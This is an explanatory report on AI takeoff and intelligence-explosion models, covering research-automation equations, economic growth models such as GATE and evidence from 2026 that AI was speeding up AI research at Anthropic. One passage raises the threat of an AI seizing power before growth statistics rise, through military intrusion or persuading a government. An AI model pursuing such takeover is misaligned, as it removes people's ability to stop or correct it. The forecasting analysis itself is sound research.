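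METR also considers a more general formula that covers the cases in between. Tadepalli uses a formula of this type for research made up of many tasks. Its key parameter, σ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling on the speed-up is 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). That is the simple ceiling when σ is 0, but it is far higher at the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses:

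| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with σ = 0 | Ceiling with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

At the higher value, the ceiling soon stops being the practical limit, because no company has enough AI labour to get near it. If AI labour only equals human labour, research capacity can at most double, which happens once AI can do half of the tasks. Teaching the AI more tasks after that doesn't increase capacity, because the same computing power is just spread across more tasks.

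Tadepalli concludes that an explosion requires two kinds of progress, neither of which can replace the other. AI has to become more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient, so that the same computing power supplies more AI labour. Each time cumulative research doubles, both the supply of AI labour and the research ceiling must more than double. The requirement for AI labour is essentially the returns ratio again. The requirement for the ceiling is new, and it matters for the period before the threshold because AI in this model never fully automates research. An explosion can still happen if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough, even though it never reaches zero.

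Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of cumulative research doubles the ceiling 3.45 times and the supply of AI labour 1.07 times. Both numbers must be above 1 for an explosion, but the estimates are uncertain enough that both could be below it. The explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. He therefore considers the rate of efficiency progress the most valuable thing to measure. His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for training new systems, so a shortage for either purpose could prevent an explosion even if both numbers are above 1.

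### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model includes partial automation from the start, as did some of its predecessors, including one by Davidson. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that these predecessors split research into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) it would take to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them.

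In the AI Futures Model, AI takes over coding first. The share of coding tasks it can do rises with effective compute and reaches 100% at the Automated Coder milestone. The modelers also fit this rise to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. Coding labour and computing power then combine to produce experiments. Both have diminishing returns. Quadrupling the number of coders working in parallel only doubles the effective coding labour, and extra code helps less when there are too few chips to test it on.

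The other part of the model is research taste. The modelers assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments as a median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute and eventually passes that of the best people. Better software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, so the feedback starts before the Automated Coder arrives and gets stronger afterward.

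How long the pre-threshold period lasts depends largely on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes three ways to estimate this:

- **Time horizon.** METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes half of the time. The modelers extrapolate this upward, but they don't know what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.
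- **Uplift.** They estimate how many times faster engineers at AI companies now work because of AI, then extrapolate to the speed-up that an Automated Coder would give.
- **Revenue.** They use AI revenue as the indicator instead.

The modelers were surprised that all three gave quite similar dates. They prefer uplift, which they also extrapolate in a simpler model with three parameters. An uplift of 1 means no help, so uplift minus 1 measures AI's contribution. If AI and human work are interchangeable, uplift minus 1 is the ratio of AI labour to human labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated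 Coder would arrive in May 2028.

An error in today's uplift changes the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder less than an error in the doubling time does. If uplift is actually 1.5, the Automated Coder arrives five months later. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, it arrives 21 months later. The years before the threshold are therefore useful to such a model mainly because they show how quickly AI's contribution is growing.

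METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) stops about where the standard equation starts. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so its author treats it as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of how fast takeoff will be afterward. The AI Futures Model covers both stages, and in 2026 its makers added a limit like the one Ord emphasizes. In the model, software improvements now take effect only after the company has trained a new system with them, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff.

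### From gradual to sudden

A 2020 post, *Modelling Continuous Progress*, puts gradual and sudden self-improvement into one equation, so that they differ by a single number. It starts from Bostrom's fraction, effort divided by difficulty, with difficulty falling as intelligence rises:

rate of change of I = (c + f × I) × I

Here I is the AI's intelligence, c is the constant effort that people put in, and f is the fraction of its intelligence that the AI can usefully apply to improving itself. The fraction follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − T))), where T is the level of intelligence that counts as AGI and d sets how steep the curve is. If d is infinite, f jumps from 0 to 1 when the AI reaches T, which is the sudden takeoff that Bostrom's account suggests. As d gets smaller, AI below T contributes more and the change is more gradual. The case d = 0 is defined separately to mean no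 self-improvement.

In the simulations, smaller values of d made growth accelerate earlier and more smoothly. With d at 0.5, the AI reached T after 1.5 units of time, compared with more than 2 in the sudden case.

Part of that head start comes from the shape of the curve. If I is 1 today and T is 4, then with d at 0.5, f is already 18%, so AI is contributing noticeably to its own improvement. With d at 5, f is less than one part in a million. The two versions give different values for the present as well as the future, so measuring how much AI speeds up research today would help to choose between them.

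The other part comes from T, which the author fixed in advance at the same value for every d. This fixed-difficulty assumption also supports Christiano's claim that slow takeoff comes sooner. If T is lower in the sudden case, the head start can disappear or reverse.

The author also tried to reproduce Christiano's doubling test. A small d was not enough to pass it, so the author also made self-improvement five times as powerful. The first doubling in the sudden case was scaled to match the world economy's current 23 years or so. That case had two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year. The most gradual case had doublings of nine years, four years and about one year, which counts as a slow takeoff. The author called the step from AI's intelligence to the world economy an "irresponsible assumption". Economic models need many more parts to connect the two.

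### Would anyone notice the start?

If acceleration begins before full automation, rising growth rates might serve as a warning, but Ord doubts they would reveal much about where the process is heading. If some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, an economist who assumes the standard equation would infer that r is above 1 and a singularity is coming. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure will grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out.

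Li and colleagues start from full automation, as the standard equation does, but let improvements arrive at random moments, more often as AI gets better. Whether an explosion happens still depends on whether λ/β is above 1, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. That range narrows only in proportion to the time remaining. If a forecast is uncertain by a third, that means five months when the explosion is 15 months away and one month when it is three months away.

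They also calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their illustrative example, where each improvement is 5% and the risk of error is 5%, the answer is about 45 improvements, which take nearly ten months of a process lasting about 17 months. This observer sees each improvement as it happens and knows exactly how often improvements came before the acceleration and how quickly the rate would rise in an explosion. People outside an AI company see far less, mostly finished models. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report how long a round of improvement currently takes, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

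## How do economic models represent work that is only partly automated?

Economists treat the economy as a long list of tasks, let machines take over one after another, and calculate what happens to total output. They already had this method because machines have been taking over tasks from people for centuries. Models of self-accelerating AI research, by contrast, leave out most of the economy. Before AI can do everything, it will do some of the tasks in offices, hospitals and chip factories while people do the rest, and the money it earns will pay for better AI.

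Davidson (2023) applied this approach to takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how much time would pass between when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could take over all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain, so it includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not tightening the joint. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably fit AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. He is therefore measuring what AI could do, even if few firms are using it that way.

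Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles, and at 50% it might already be transforming the world. At 20%, AI could raise world output by about a tenth, or $10 trillion a year.

### The feedback loop

Davidson's computer model repeats four steps for each short interval of time:

1. It multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the computing power that a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The result is the effective compute in that run.
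2. The effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do.
3. AI takes over those tasks, provided there are enough chips to run it. This raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms.
4. The extra output pays for a larger training run, and the research makes each dollar go further, so the next interval starts with more effective compute.

People also invest more as AI improves. The model assumes that this spending grows much faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks. With Davidson's best guesses for every input, human effort alone would take AI from doing 20% of tasks to 100% in about 12 years. AI's contribution cuts this to about five years.

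Because the loop starts with partial automation, the model also describes the economy before the threshold. In the median simulation, world output is doubling every 21 years when full automation is ten years away, which is close to today's pace. The doubling time falls to about eight years with five years left, and to 2.4 years with two years left. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

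The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, guesses that a couple of doublings would each take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before. None of the five doublings since 1913 was that abrupt. The report sets the cutoff for a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense at a quarter, so its best guess is close to that cutoff.

### The gap in effective compute

The second step requires a guess about how much harder it is to build AI that can do all work than AI that can do a fifth of it. Davidson measures the difference in effective compute. His best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times as much plausible.

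The evidence on the size of the gap is weak and conflicting. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as it had used for GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size, or about five tenfold steps, might cross the gap. In humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. Extended far beyond the data, this relationship suggests that one or two steps would be enough. But this extrapolation ignores the possibility that AI will be much better at some tasks than others, in which case it could do a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest.

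The gap between AI that can *readily* do a fifth of a job and AI that can do all of it also depends on how work is organized. If a firm has to redesign the whole job before AI can take over a fifth of it, then AI that can readily do that fifth may be almost good enough to do the whole job, which would make the gap small. The gap would be large if the easiest tasks need training on exercises that last seconds and the hardest need training on projects that last months.

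The speed of takeoff depends largely on the size of the gap, because the length of takeoff is roughly the gap divided by the rate of progress. Davidson estimated that progress without help from AI would be about half a step a year, so four steps would take eight years. Two steps would take only two or three years, because a company can progress quickly at first by using a larger share of the world's existing chips for a single training run. It could perhaps triple that share every year until it reaches a limit. This might cover about one step, which is half of a two-step gap but only a quarter of a four-step gap.

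When Davidson varied his inputs one at a time, only the total compute that AGI requires mattered more than the gap. The total matters partly because it limits the gap. If AGI needs a thousand times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the gap can't be more than three orders of magnitude.

### How long from 20% to 100%?

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. He raised the probability of a very short takeoff, mainly because capabilities might jump, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30% to account for practical delays. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that the passage from 20% to 100% would take less than three months, about 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten.

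The transition is slower when measured from the point where AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI research (on both chips and algorithms) to the point where it can do all of them. For this transition, Davidson gave a 10% chance of less than one year, 50% of less than five and 80% of less than 12. He expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI might already be doing 40% of research tasks when it reaches 20% of all cognitive tasks. The economy-wide transition therefore happens while AI is already speeding up research considerably, whereas the research transition also includes the slower years before that.

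These figures date from the first half of 2023, and some were soon out of date. Davidson had guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034. Within months, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this felt "way too conservative". Davidson's median estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI was higher than some other estimates. When he lowered it by a factor of 100,000, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median passage in the simulations shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Kannegieter, who reviewed the report at length, offered five arguments for later dates.

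Later forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, replaced some of the guesses with measurements of what AI can do. Davidson's 2023 model also omitted the supply of training data, which he addresses in a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page. He argues that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but won't prevent one. So the percentages are best read as one forecaster's view at about the time GPT-4 appeared.

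### Complements and substitutes

How much output rises when AI takes over a task depends on how well other tasks can make up for a shortage. Economists usually represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, each x is the amount of one task done, and each a is the weight of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements, like cooking and serving in a restaurant, where extra meals are useless if nobody can carry them to the tables. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, like bus and train journeys. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

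Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and produces one unit of each, so that total output is 1. AI then takes over some of the tasks and does 100 times as much of each, while people go on doing the others as before. Total output becomes:

| σ | Half automated | Nine tenths automated | 99% automated | All automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strong complements) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 100 |
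| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 63 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 83 | 98 | 100 |

In the top row, output less than triples when AI has taken over nine tenths of the work and does 100 times as much of it. Nearly all of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. In the bottom row, output is already 30 times as high when AI has taken over half of the work.

Steady automation can therefore have sudden effects. If AI takes over ten of the tasks every year and σ is 0.3, output grows by about 6% a year for the first five years, by 35% in the ninth year and 37-fold in the tenth. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because output less than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

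The example assumes that people stay in the jobs they started with. If everyone whom AI replaces instead moves to the remaining tasks and does them equally well, output is much higher. With σ at 0.3, it reaches 2.7 instead of 1.3 when AI has taken over half of the tasks, and 26 instead of 2.7 at nine tenths. Partial automation therefore raises output much more if workers can change occupations quickly, for example from accountant to nurse or electrician.

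Davidson's model moves people to the tasks that AI has not automated, and its σ is two thirds. When AI automates half of the tasks, output rises at least twofold, because people have only half as many tasks to cover. With unlimited AI workers on the automated half, it could rise up to eightfold. When AI automates three quarters of the tasks, the range is fourfold to about 60-fold. Much work also needs buildings and machines, which limits output further. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise output only about sixfold.

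### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies many models of AI research, thinks the economy resembles the top row of the table. He calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links", after the saying about chains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3 and calculate the gain from doing some tasks with unlimited productivity while nothing else changes:

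gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that currently goes to those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by just under 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, automating all of it would raise output by just under a fifth. The second result depends heavily on σ, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

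American history gives the argument some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023, yet economic growth stayed fairly stable. They call these measurements "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when. They calculate that without new automation after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines improve faster than people do, so automating more tasks keeps an economy growing.

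In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation also speeds up research, which brings more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

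In the slower scenario, the economy looks the same for 75 years whether AI will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them. The first case ends in explosive growth and the second in very slow growth. Two people who disagree about whether there is a threshold could therefore make the same predictions about the economy for those 75 years.

The main objection is that automation may come much sooner, and a weak link limits output only until it is automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's argument but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation than Jones is willing to consider. Davidson and three co-authors make a related point with a 2026 model in which progress in one field helps others. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in that model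 can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

Weak links may also make the period before full automation more dangerous than one would expect from the growth figures. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a chain breaks when any one link breaks. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

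### GATE

In 2025 the research organization Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which connects AI development to the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, takes the idea of a gap in effective compute from Davidson and assumes that tasks are complements. Its default σ is about 0.61, almost the same as the value Tadepalli uses for AI research.

GATE's main addition is a theory of investment. Davidson assumed how fast spending would grow before and after investors recognize AI's economic potential. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, research and other equipment to make people as well off as possible over time. Expanding too quickly costs extra. The planner also divides computing power between training AI that can do more tasks and running existing AI to get more done on the tasks it can already do.

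In GATE, AI takes over a task once it is able to do it and the result is worth the computing power. Users can choose whether displaced workers move freely to other tasks or can't move at all. The paper reports that this choice usually has only a modest effect on growth. The effect was much larger in the example with 100 tasks, probably because AI's abilities were fixed there, while in GATE the tasks that limit output soon become automatable too.

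In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, with the model's default settings, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when the share is somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then made the model more conservative by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and workers can't change tasks. Growth in this version was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

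Some of the default predictions are wrong. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to the Stargate data centers. The model also predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They take the difference in investment as some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI, though they admit that the model may be wrong.

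The second explanation seems more likely, at least for the early years. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power will automate each task, so it can safely spend trillions long before AI earns anything. Real investors don't know this. When Potlogea and Ho made investors uncertain and let developers capture only part of the value, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to around 15%, which is still far above actual investment.

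GATE also leaves out the slow spread of new technology through firms and AI's need for robots to do physical work, both of which would reduce growth. But it leaves out progress in other technologies too, which would increase growth. In its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description rather than a precise forecast.

### Who decides which tasks come first?

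Davidson's model and GATE both assume the order and timing of automation rather than deriving them from economics. In GATE, the share of automated tasks stays at its starting level until effective compute enters the gap, the range over which automation goes from that level to complete. Each tenfold increase within the gap automates an equal share of the tasks that were not automated at the start. If the gap spans four tenfold increases and effective compute grows tenfold each year, AI takes over a quarter of those tasks each year and finishes in four years. With a gap of eight tenfold increases, automation takes eight years, and with no gap, AI takes over all of those tasks at once.

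These models aren't evidence that automation will be gradual, because gradual automation is one of their assumptions. Yudkowsky could use the same equations, set the gap close to zero, and get an ordinary economy followed by explosive growth. Byrnes would reject the second step of Davidson's loop, since he thinks no amount of computing power would turn today's kind of AI into superintelligence.

Even a detail of the assumed automation schedule can change what a model predicts for the years before the threshold. Davidson's code calculates the requirements for automating 5%, 10% and 50% of tasks from two numbers: the requirement for AGI and the size of the gap between that and the requirement for 20% of tasks. One critic raised the requirement for AGI a thousandfold and kept the requirement for 20% of tasks the same. This should not have affected the easy tasks, but the model now needed only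 about a twelfth as much effective compute to automate the first 5%. As a result, the rapid increase in AI investment began about two and a half years earlier in the model.

The schedule also explains much of the disagreement about growth. Jones and Tonetti's slow and explosive scenarios have the same σ and differ mainly in how fast machines improve. Potlogea and Ho likewise found that much stronger bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration in GATE, where computing power soon automates the tasks holding back output.

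The early years of automation may not show which schedule is right. In the cautious version of GATE, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually automate all of them. The two schedules are identical until AI reaches 30%, so investors cannot distinguish them by observing automation before then.

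## What has AI's impact been so far, and which theories does it support?

By late 2026, AI had clearly changed how AI companies do research, but the world economy was still growing at an ordinary pace. Each fact fits a different theory of takeoff, so which theory the evidence favors depends on whether AI's impact is judged by changes in AI research or by economic growth.

### Output, inventions or research?

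Christiano's test uses world output. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay that this is the wrong measure for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because the point of no return may come before growth rises. Output measures what people buy and sell, and an AI able to break into military networks or persuade a government to hand over power would add almost nothing to it before doing so. People might lose the ability to stop the AI long before it built enough factories to affect the statistics.

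Output can also rise suddenly even when the technology improves steadily. Suppose AI can do an accountant's work for $640 an hour, people do it for $40, and the cost of the AI halves every three months. Almost nobody buys it for the first year, and then every firm has a reason to switch at about the same time. An economy of weak links produces a similar effect, because most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. So the economy's growth rate, whether ordinary or booming, doesn't prove how quickly AI is improving.

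Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggested looking at physical technology instead. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over the past 20 years. She then supposes that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace would happen in each calendar year.

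On the fast view, physical technology hardly changes while AI is improving its own software. Once AI is vastly superhuman, inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. It therefore builds up over years, and physical technology starts to speed up before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science might make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

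Cotra's yardstick is useful because the fast and slow views make different predictions about it before the threshold as well as after. It also tracks power more closely than output does, since a country with weapons a century ahead of its rivals' could impose its will on them whatever its GDP. However, it is harder to apply than growth figures because progress in batteries and progress in spacecraft have no common unit.

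An early speed-up is most likely in AI research itself, because the people who build a model can use it before their customers can and don't need a regulator's permission to let it write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times the computing power an ordinary user has.

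National accounts would barely show the change. If a company has 5,000 researchers who each do $1 million worth of work a year, and AI makes all of them ten times as productive, the gain is $45 billion a year. That is less than 0.05% of world output. The larger effect on the economy comes later, when the company sells better AI and other firms learn to use it.

### Revenue and growth

AI revenue has grown faster than Christiano guessed in 2023, when he expected it to increase tenfold every two or three years, or between 2.2-fold and 3.2-fold a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or fifteenfold over the two years. In the first months of 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

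The rising growth rate may not be a sign of AI speeding up its own development, because a change in the mix of companies can also produce it. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its growth rate once it earned most of the revenue. By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when AI progress had supposedly doubled.

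Nothing comparable has happened to the world economy. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, about the same as in recent decades and far below the 19% a year needed to double output in four years. Even $100 billion in AI industry revenue would equal only about 0.1% of world output. If that revenue grew tenfold every year, it would reach $10 trillion in two years.

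### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

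METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to messier work.

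The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on some benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

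Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That explanation no longer fits when unreleased models are included. Outsiders lack the data on these models that would show them an acceleration early.

The cause of an acceleration can't be inferred from the acceleration alone. Epoch AI found an earlier one in April 2024, when the best ECI score of any company began rising 90% faster. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. AI was not yet doing much AI research, so the pace can nearly double without recursive self-improvement. METR's baseline begins at about the time of that earlier acceleration, so the doubling since October 2025 is measured against a pace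 that was already fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the latest speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more when it began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, measured multiplicatively, it makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast.

This estimate matters most for theories of takeoff, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the trend in benchmark scores, but they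 have to trust METR about how much of it AI caused.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### A threshold at two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Research automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

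In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but not yet a twofold one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

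The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these numbers, but what Anthropic told the public depended on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration by early November. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended stock market filing that it had met that threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

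In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Theories whose equations start at full automation also leave out this period, but a company that leaves it out of a risk report may fail to prepare for it. Within six months of its review, METR was estimating how large the speed-up had become.

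### What the companies report

Anthropic's figures measure work done rather than progress made. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on researcher uplift, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

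Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's first result for AI-led research. If "leading" meant that Claude did 26% of the work alone and people did the rest without help, AI would raise total research labour by about a third. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI's help with work that people lead.

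Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, and that people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. It warned that overall progress probably won't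 speed up as much as coding and experiments have, because research has many other bottlenecks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, added surveys of researchers and a version of the ECI to the counts of code and experiments. One of its survey questions became important in the argument over METR's findings.

### How much faster are the researchers?

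If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra explains step by step:

1. Progress in capabilities comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better algorithms. METR says growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms have to account for the whole increase. If they normally supply half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
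2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, as in a simple Cobb-Douglas formula, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping progress at the new pace therefore takes a growing amount of help, and after several months the necessary uplift may be about ten.

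Cotra says a tenfold uplift is like researchers living through ten days for every day in the outside world, which differs from giving each researcher a team of ten. She found it striking that Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he at first accepted similar reasoning, then changed his mind. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees picked an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. Tadepalli calculates that even an uplift of seven would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up the best AI models.

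The first of these percentages follows if doubling the speed of research takes four times as many researchers. A staff cut to one fiftieth of its size would then work at about a seventh of its old speed. A company in that position would be close to having what the AI Futures Project defines as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), but METR's interviews don't suggest that companies are that close.

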